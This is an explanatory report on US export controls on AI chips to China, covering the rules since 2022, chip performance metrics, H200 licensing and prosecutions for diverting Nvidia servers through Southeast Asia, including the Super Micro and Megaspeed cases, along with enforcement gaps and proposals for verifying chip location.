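# China's instruments for AI competition: export-control circumvention, domestic chips and covert influence

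## What the United States restricts and how to read the rules

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the processors that companies use to build and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The restrictions are export controls, which require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain places or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. American officials, researchers and journalists report that China has three ways of speeding up its own AI development or slowing that of the United States: getting around the controls, building a chip industry that the controls cannot reach, and covertly influencing American debates about AI. To judge these claims, readers need to know what the chips do, when each rule was in force, and what the usual units of computing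 power measure.

### Chips and computing power

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, computers adjust these numbers until the model's output fits a body of data. During inference, they run the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both consist mostly of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, so a developer with more computing power can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users.

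AI development depends on talent, electricity and data as well as chips. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, grants that China produces more science and engineering PhDs than the United States, generates several times as much electricity, and has the same access to public internet data. It also reports that Chinese technology companies repeatedly name a shortage of AI chips as their greatest bottleneck.

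An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was originally made for drawing images. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known GPUs, and AMD is its main American competitor. A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and an AI chip may combine several. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory packaged beside the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. Nvidia's B300, its flagship in 2025, has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. Over the years, Washington has restricted finished chips, foundry work, HBM, and the machines used to make chips or memory.

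Processing speed largely determines how fast a chip trains a model. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, matters more for inference. A limit on the performance of each chip does not by itself limit how much computing power a country can buy, because developers link chips into clusters of thousands and can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. This takes more money, electricity and networking, but the added expense can be small. Nvidia planned a version of its B300 chip for China, the B30A, with half the performance. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20 per cent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

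### The rules in order

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. The rules usually assign a buyer the nationality of the country where its ultimate parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. They often refer to China as part of "Country Group D:5", the countries under an American arms embargo, and they treat Hong Kong as part of China. They also cover many chips made outside the United States, because BIS claims authority over foreign products that depend on American technology or equipment. When a sale needs a licence, the chance of getting one depends on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" BIS will normally refuse, while under "case-by-case review" it may approve or refuse. The newest documents also use the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, which a presidential order has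 put in place of "artificial intelligence".

*Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, outlines the controls up to 2025. The sequence below adds the later rules.

- May 2019: BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip-design company, on its Entity List. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell Huawei American technology. The measure restricted one buyer and its affiliates, and other Chinese companies could still buy AI chips.
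- October 2022: BIS restricted advanced AI chips for all of China, together with equipment for making advanced chips. The main test had two parts, arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links.
- October 2023: BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one based on performance per area of silicon. The A800 and H800 now needed licences, and Nvidia designed the slower H20 to fit the new limits.
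- December 2024: BIS restricted HBM sold separately to China, which Chinese chip designers needed for their own processors, and tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of licensing tiers for AI chips with new controls on the parameters of some models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.
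- April 2025: BIS required a licence for the H20, which stopped the trade. It reversed course in July.
- January 2026: BIS moved the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, BIS required licences for chips going to data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, extended the chip controls to five countries with a high risk of diversion, and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

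Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts" since 2022. These changes are often misreported. Commentators sometimes cite the AI Diffusion Rule as if it had been binding, which it never was, and others call the H20 banned or legal without giving a date. In March 2025, a Chinese internet company could buy H20s from Nvidia without an American licence. In May, the same purchase required a licence that BIS was not granting, and by the autumn it was possible again with a licence. The July reversal kept the licence requirement, and in October 2025 IFP still described the H20 as needing a licence and approved only in limited quantities.

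### Total processing performance

The American rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips do short-number arithmetic faster, and the multiplication corrects for that: a chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets about the same score either way. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022 and 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

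1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H20 performs about 296 trillion:

296 × 8 = 2,368

Both inputs are "dense" figures. Nvidia's specifications also list a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100, but this applies only when half of certain numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. The rules don't count the speedup from skipping zeros, so using the larger figure would wrongly double the chip's score.

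Under the October 2023 rule, a data-centre chip fell into the top tier of control if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from assembling the same power from many small, efficient chips that each had a TPP under 4,800. A lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

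The H100 and the H20 share a die design of about 814 square millimetres, which gives them densities of about 19.4 and 2.9. The H100 is at more than three times the top-tier limit. The H20 is far below the top tier but only just below the lower one. It scores 2,368 against a threshold of 2,400 on one test, and its density is 2.9 against a threshold of 3.2. Four trillion more operations a second would have brought it under export controls. Nvidia plainly designed the H20 to stay just below the thresholds, which was lawful.

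According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the US government imposed a licence requirement in April 2025 on the H20 and on any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. TPP measures neither property, and the H20's TPP score had not changed.

### The H100-equivalent

Chinese companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing power as a number of H100 chips. Epoch AI bases the conversion on dense 8-bit operations per second, so an H20 counts as about 0.15 H100-equivalents (296 ÷ 1,979). Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 restriction, equal to around 220,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing by 0.15 gives roughly 1.5 million physical chips. Reports may use either number, and a reader who compares one source's count of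 H20s with another's H100-equivalents can be off by a factor of almost seven.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 4,800 |

The H100-equivalent measures arithmetic and leaves out memory, as the last column shows. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, but it moves data about a fifth faster. If a model's parameters fill 70 gigabytes, the chip has to read all 70 from memory to produce each successive piece of text for a single user. This takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds and an H20 about 17.5, so the H20 is better for that job. When a server handles many users at once, each reading of the parameters serves all of them, so arithmetic becomes the limit again and the H100 is faster. A stock of H20s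 is therefore worth much more for some kinds of inference than its H100-equivalents suggest, but about what they suggest for training.

The H100-equivalent also leaves out networking and software. The H800 counts as a full H100-equivalent even though its links to other chips run at less than half the H100's speed, which is a bigger handicap in larger clusters. According to IFP, the software for Huawei's AI chips is prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters, so the chips' peak speed overstates the performance developers get. The unit works well for adding up large stocks of different chips but poorly for judging whether a particular company can do a particular job.

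### Licences for the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the current terms. It allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are within both limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the TPP limit, and even the halved B30A would be well over it, with almost double the TPP of an H100.

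To qualify, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States, so if American customers have received a million H200s, customers in China and Macau can receive at most 500,000. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users with headquarters in China or any of several other countries. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and must do so in the United States.

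TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so to meet that last condition a chip has to enter the United States before it goes to China, and it incurs a 25 per cent tariff on entry, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains. The policy also covers only end users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia, still faces a presumption of denial.

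The number of chips involved under these terms depends on whether one counts requests, approvals or shipments. The licence records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) cover requests to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, of which BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of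 the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping them.

Chips that have shipped may still not have reached Chinese developers. Reuters reported, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The storage figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would come to only $4,000 per stored chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia has not booked most of that stock as sales, or the estimate is too high. Until that is resolved, neither the 879,000 approvals nor the 600,000 stored chips should be included in a count of the computing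 power that Chinese developers can use.

Congress may change the terms again. By 4 December 2026 the leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had also agreed. The package would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). H200 sales remain subject to case-by-case licensing.

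### Four kinds of conduct

Press reports often use "evasion" for any way a Chinese company gets American computing power despite the controls. The word covers four kinds of conduct that differ in legal status and in what readers can infer from them.

Illegal diversion means sending controlled goods to a destination or user other than the one declared. For example, a trader might tell the manufacturer that servers are for a data centre in Southeast Asia, then send them on to China. This is the only one of the four that necessarily breaks American law. The violation is the export itself, or a later transfer that BIS has not licensed. Epoch AI notes that reselling the chips within China is not illegal under Chinese law. A Shenzhen shop that openly advertises H100s is therefore good evidence that diverted chips are reaching the market, but not that Chinese police are ignoring a crime.

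Buying chips designed to fit the rules is legal. Large numbers of A800s, H800s and H20s reached China this way, including H20s equivalent to roughly 220,000 H100s. These purchases may have weakened the controls, but the remedy is to change the thresholds, as BIS did for this reason in October 2023.

Stockpiling means buying before a rule takes effect. Analysts have taken apart a number of Huawei's AI chips, and according to IFP every known example contained processor dies from TSMC and HBM from the Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix. IFP describes these parts as stock built up before Washington tightened the rules on them. Stockpiling can still be unlawful if the purchases broke an earlier rule. In 2020 BIS extended its restrictions on Huawei to chips that foreign foundries make for the company with American technology. If another company ordered dies from TSMC on Huawei's behalf after that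 change, without a licence, that would be diversion, even if the order came before the later rules on AI chips. A company that depends on a stockpile may keep production healthy for a year or two, then see it fall sharply when the stock runs out.

Remote access means using chips in a data centre in another country over the internet. The hardware never enters China, so counts of smuggled chips don't include it. As of April 2026, Epoch AI described the practice as generally permitted, subject to checks on the end use and on sanctioned parties. The November rule changed that for large volumes. A contract that ran in 2025 is not a violation merely because it would need a licence today, although Morrison Foerster warns that BIS accompanied the new rule with "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements.

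One company can do all four. It might train a model on H800s it bought legally, add diverted H100s, rent more capacity in Malaysia, and serve customers using H20s it stockpiled just before the April 2025 licence requirement. Evidence that it used American chips does not show which of these it did.

### What each government says it wants

American officials have given more than one reason for the controls. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls advanced computing power essential to both the economy and the military, and refers to "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource". The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule cites concern about military and intelligence uses of AI: helping to develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. The January 2026 decision on the H200 also had a commercial reason. Kessler, who announced it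 for the Bureau, said controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

These purposes call for different measures of success. If the aim is to keep a lead in total computing power, 10,000 diverted chips hardly matter against a stock of millions. If it is to keep one military laboratory from training one model, 10,000 chips may be enough for the controls to fail. If it is to keep Chinese developers as customers, legal sales are a success, even though they reduce the lead in computing power.

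Beijing says the American controls harm others besides China. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that objection in July, when Congress moved to put three China-focused export measures into the defence bill. Beijing's stated long-term goal is self-sufficiency in advanced AI chips. This can conflict with getting computing power quickly, because Chinese companies that buy Nvidia chips buy fewer from Huawei. The H200s are waiting in Hong Kong because of that conflict.

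### Ordered, paid for, tolerated or merely useful

"China" in a headline may mean the central government, a city, a state-owned company, a private company or a single trader. So for each instrument, it is worth asking whether the Chinese state ordered the conduct, paid for it, tolerated it or merely benefited from it. Each answer requires different evidence.

Showing that the state ordered something requires an instruction from an official body, or proof that the person acting worked for one. Evidence of payment includes subsidies, procurement contracts and investments by state funds, but general support for a company does not prove that the state paid for everything the company did. Toleration requires that officials knew of the conduct, had the power and a legal basis to stop it, and let it continue. Benefit requires only that the result served the state's aims, and it supports no conclusion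 about intent. A common mistake is to infer an order from benefit merely because China is an authoritarian country. The Chinese government's unusual power over companies makes an order easier to imagine, but showing that one was given still requires evidence.

If the Shenzhen shop's H100s left the United States under a false declaration, the American exporter or a middleman broke American law. The shop's advertisements contain no sign of an official order. If a public university buys the servers out of its budget, the state has paid for that purchase, but this doesn't mean it commissioned the smuggling. Officials can surely see advertisements that journalists find easily, but they have no Chinese law against resale to enforce, so "tolerated" here means only that Beijing has declined to police another country's export rules. Benefit is the easiest of the four to establish, since Chinese developers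 gain computing power, although the sale also takes a customer away from the domestic chipmakers Beijing wants to build up.

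## How controlled servers are diverted to China, and how the diversion is traced

Illegal diversion depends on a false declaration. The goods in the American cases are mostly complete servers, which are data-centre computers that typically hold eight GPUs and cost several hundred thousand dollars each. A server may pass through half a dozen companies between Nvidia and its final user, and investigators look for mismatches in the records of sales, shipments and payments.

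Most of the public detail about diversion comes from American prosecutions. An indictment contains accusations that a grand jury has approved after hearing only the government's side, and several of the cases below have not reached trial. The cases are good evidence of how diversion works but poor evidence of how common it is, because prosecutors can charge only the schemes that somebody noticed.

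### The route, link by link

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs to server makers, such as Dell and Super Micro Computer, which sell the finished machines to distributors, cloud companies and other buyers. Nvidia therefore often has no contract with the final user. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in early December that diversion was hard to control because the leak was probably at Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Nvidia can still refuse to supply particular companies, question orders that look too large, and ask to see its products in a customer's data centre, where its staff can compare serial numbers with sales records.

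The server maker is better placed, because it receives the purchase order. Its compliance staff are supposed to establish who will use the machines and where, and to hold the order if the answers are inconsistent. American export law counts being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, so a seller can't escape liability by deliberately not asking. The false statement at this stage is usually a signed promise about the end user. According to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*, Tommy Shad English, claiming to represent a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them containing controlled chips, and certified that they were not for China. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, prosecutors accuse English and two others of planning to ship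 the goods through Thailand to China. The Daily Signal, citing the criminal complaint, reported that Nvidia and Super Micro had tipped off law enforcement, and by February 2024 the sale had collapsed.

A seller can also check whether the buyer could run the servers it has ordered. In a California case described below, 27 restricted servers cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion buys almost 9,000 servers. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so running all of them would take some 90 megawatts before cooling, about as much as a large data centre uses. A company that orders on this scale should be able to name the building and show the electricity contract. If it says the machines are in a warehouse, the seller should ask why such expensive equipment is sitting unused while it loses value.

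An American distributor that sends servers abroad is itself an exporter and must get a licence and name the true recipient. A cloud company is harder to judge because it rents computing power to others, so it has a legitimate reason to buy thousands of GPUs and no obvious limit on how many it needs. The seller has to ask who the cloud company's customers are and whether the machines are switched on.

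Some buyers of controlled servers are front companies whose only role is to appear on the paperwork. In May 2025, BIS told sellers to be wary of customers that had bought no such equipment before the October 2022 controls, and of data centres that can't show they have the power and cooling for it. Another warning sign is paperwork that gives a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport, as the final destination. Payments can be even more revealing. Shipping companies normally charge for carrying servers and have no reason to pay for them, but Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reported that two Malaysian shipping companies paid a Californian distributor, EarthMade Computer, more than $176 million between January and October 2024.

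Brokers in China find the buyers and tell the shippers where to deliver. They mostly use encrypted messages, so investigators need a participant's phone or a participant willing to talk. When they have neither, bank records can help. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* concerns Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, whose company in California sent chips to firms in Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors say those firms paid nothing and the money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. The American seller never hears of the end user in China, so the end user may make no false statement to anyone. Its name appears, if at all, in brokers' messages, delivery addresses or public tenders.

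### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men over the largest diversion scheme yet made public. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies the company that bought the servers only as "Company-1", based in Southeast Asia.

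Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told Company-1's executives to order servers in the company's name. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly produced false records that named Company-1 as the end user. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to send the servers to China. Prosecutors list Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 as the controlled chips, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026).

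Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department says at least $510 million worth went to China in the few weeks from late April to mid-May 2025, and it is only for those weeks that this figure applies. The $2.5 billion is roughly the most that could have reached China through this buyer over the two years, though news reports often give it as the amount smuggled. "$2.5 billion scheme" is still a fair description of the accusation, because the charge is conspiracy, which covers what people agreed to do as well as what they did.

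The $510 million may reflect a rush ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales to much of Southeast Asia from 15 May 2025. BIS abandoned the rule only two days before that date, so until then anyone using a front company in the region had a reason to hurry. If they did hurry, the rate in those weeks was unusually high, and extending it over two years would give far too large a total.

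Prosecutors say the defendants used thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro servers to hide that the real ones were missing. For an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, the defendants allegedly set out the replicas in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented, and later reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker as they allegedly unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro's boxes.

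An inspector who counts boxes and reads stickers can miss this kind of substitution. Switching on a server and reading the identity stored in each GPU would reveal it, but that takes power, time and technical staff, which aren't available in a warehouse full of boxed servers.

### What the superseding indictment adds

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one in the same case. It adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen, and names Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. In the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Attorney General Todd Blanche said that Shao coordinated shipments to China and placed orders through his own companies to hide that the servers were for Megaspeed and Chinese customers. The indictment also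 alleges that he financed the purchases, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors quoted in AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) say that Megaspeed "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" but also helps get Nvidia hardware into China.

The new charges mainly concern what happened after Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on sales to Megaspeed in late February 2025. The Commerce Department had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a summary of court papers and news-agency reports, says that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and that Liaw wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Liaw also allegedly pressed compliance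 staff to hurry their review of orders they found suspicious. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list. A month later, prosecutors say, Liaw texted Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for a new allocation of servers and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?"

The dates suggest that Company-1 and Megaspeed are different companies, though they appear to have overlapping suppliers and brokers. Super Micro blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, but the $510 million worth of servers went through Company-1 in April and May, and Super Micro was still auditing Company-1's stock in August. So the $2.5 billion figure applies to Company-1, and public accounts of the indictment don't include a comparable figure for Megaspeed.

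Prosecutors say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, and Inquisitr reports that a conglomerate was among the alleged military-linked buyers. Prosecutors also describe Shao's electronics company as affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. If true, this makes the case more serious than smuggling for internet companies, but it doesn't establish whether any server reached a military laboratory or what anyone used it for. Large Chinese conglomerates sell to both the armed forces and civilians, and "ties" can mean anything from ownership to a single supply contract. The brokers' messages about delivery addresses could settle where the servers went if prosecutors produce them at trial.

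### What is charged, admitted and denied

Liaw, Chang and Shao each face three charges: conspiring to violate the export-control law, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the United States. Prosecutors said in March that the export-control count carries a maximum sentence of 20 years and the others five years each. They have to prove that each man knowingly joined an agreement to break the law, but not where every server went, so convictions on all counts would not confirm that $2.5 billion worth of servers was delivered.

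Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers declined to comment on the new indictment. Before prosecutors added Shao to the case, Liaw's trial was due to begin in March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang and Shao are fugitives. Shao is probably in China, according to AP, which had not established whether he has a lawyer.

Sun is the only one of the four to have admitted guilt. On 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts, one of which, obstruction of justice, was not among the March charges (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The plea makes it very hard to argue that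 there was no scheme, since a conspiracy requires more than one person. It does not prove Liaw's guilt, because a jury would have to judge his knowledge and intent separately. A defence lawyer will also point out that Sun has reason to please the prosecution while he awaits sentencing.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, Megaspeed or Nvidia. Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process, and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Megaspeed did not immediately respond to the December indictment. In November it had said it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with American export rules. It has also announced an internal inquiry.

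Nvidia said on 8 December that it was cooperating with the government. The week before, Huang had told Congress that the company had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Huang's statement is compatible with the indictment, because prosecutors had private messages and warehouse footage that Nvidia may never have seen. It is harder to reconcile with the no-sale listing of June 2025, which shows that Nvidia already had doubts about Megaspeed. Nvidia has also delayed its quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission while it examines possible export-control violations, so its account may change.

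### The other prosecutions

The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer. Prosecutors accuse him of buying restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, listing permitted users and destinations on false documents, and shipping them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. He is charged with conspiracy, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

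Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports between October 2024 and May 2025. Justice Department prosecutors say the company and Hsu exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The prosecutors traced over $50 million in funding for the purchases to China.

Singapore doesn't generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so in February 2025 it instead charged three men with fraud, for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines. Prosecutors can win that case without proving that any server reached China. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers were worth about $390 million, came from Dell and Super Micro, and had gone on to Malaysia, but he did not know whether they had stayed there.

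| Case | Value | Route, as alleged or admitted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted in spring 2025 | US, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
| EarthMade | Over $300 million | US, Malaysia and Singapore, China | Owner charged, October 2026 |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million, including attempts | US to China and Hong Kong | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
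| English and two others | $170 million ordered, none delivered | US, Thailand, China | Charged, March 2026 |
| Geng and Yang | Tens of millions of dollars | US, Singapore and Malaysia, China | Arrested, 2025 |
| Singapore fraud case | About $390 million | US, Singapore, Malaysia, then unknown | Charged, February 2025 |

Five of the six routes run through Southeast Asia. The region has a growing data-centre industry, so a large order from Malaysia or Thailand isn't suspicious in itself. In most of the cases, the alleged lie is about the end user, and the goods are well-known machines from well-known makers.

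The cases differ most in what the smugglers knew about the seller. English and his alleged partners approached Super Micro as outsiders, and the company reported them. Prosecutors say that by 2024 Liaw and Chang were helping Company-1 satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff. A seller's checks can stop an outsider with a false certificate, but they are much weaker when a senior executive coaches the buyer and presses the reviewers to hurry.

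### Enforcement

Prosecutions come late. Commerce opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024, and more than two years may have passed before an indictment named the company. The English order dates from October 2023, but the charges came in March 2026. Lui's alleged shipments ended in 2024, about two years before his arrest. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones appear, so by the time a court convicts anyone, the users in China have had most of the benefit. The people closest to those users are also the hardest to arrest, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

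BIS is small for an agency that has to cover every controlled technology and every country. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $235 million for 2026. Company-1 alone allegedly bought servers worth more than ten times BIS's 2026 budget. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, found that a single BIS export-control officer was covering all of Southeast Asia. More inspectors would help, but the staged warehouse suggests that the kind of inspection matters as much as the number. Advance notice gives the buyer time to prepare, and an inspector can test little when the machines aren't running.

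Much of the work therefore falls to the companies, whose record is mixed. Nvidia and Super Micro stopped the Thai order, and both eventually cut off Megaspeed. According to *Fortune*, Huang told senators that Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed because it would not open some boxes, so a physical check seems to have exposed something. But Nvidia acted about four months after Super Micro's hold, which left time for further purchases through other suppliers. Companies have no general duty to share such suspicions with each other, and each earns money from the sales it approves.

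### Verifying where a chip is

Location verification would reduce the need to trust either the buyer or a sticker. In the version that engineers discuss most, a computer at a known place sends a challenge to the chip over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

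maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a buyer says its servers are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 2 milliseconds of contacting it, the chip is no more than about 200 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip look farther away than it is, but can't make it look nearer, because no signal can travel faster than light.

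The method fails if someone extracts the key from the chip and uses it to answer the challenge from elsewhere. It can't locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected, though a few thousand chips ceasing to respond at once would be a good reason to inspect the site. It also can't identify the user, so it would not detect remote access. But it would have been a strong check against the schemes in the table, because replica servers have no GPUs to answer the challenge.

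The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law and would make exporters report any diversion they learn of. It had not become law by early December 2026. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs, including their location. The software is of little use against diversion, because an operator that has sent its servers to China will not install it.

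Beijing objects to the idea, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking or remote-shutdown functions. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. A legal requirement could therefore cost Nvidia some lawful sales in China, on top of the engineering expense. These costs are easier to justify for chips going to third countries, where the buyer has already promised to keep them in one place.

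### What the cases show about the Chinese state

None of the defendants in these cases is charged as an official or agent of the Chinese government. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors described a commercial motive, saying in March that the defendants acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". The quoted messages fit that description. Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business" and urged him to catch "early market share". These messages can be explained without a government purchasing plan, though people following one could write the same way.

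The alleged military customers are the best evidence of a closer connection to the Chinese state. If a state-owned defence company bought the servers, the state paid for part of this trade, though it may not have ordered the smuggling. The reported contacts between Megaspeed executives and a Chinese intelligence service might suggest that it did, but those contacts need separate evidence because the charges in this case concern the movement of hardware.

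The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that China had sent teams of customs officers to major ports to look for Nvidia chips. They began by enforcing Beijing's instruction to Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's China-specific models, then widened the search to smuggled advanced chips. Before that, according to the newspaper, customs had generally let such chips in if the importer paid the duty. The searches and Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s that Washington had licensed are hard to reconcile with a centrally directed programme to smuggle in American chips.

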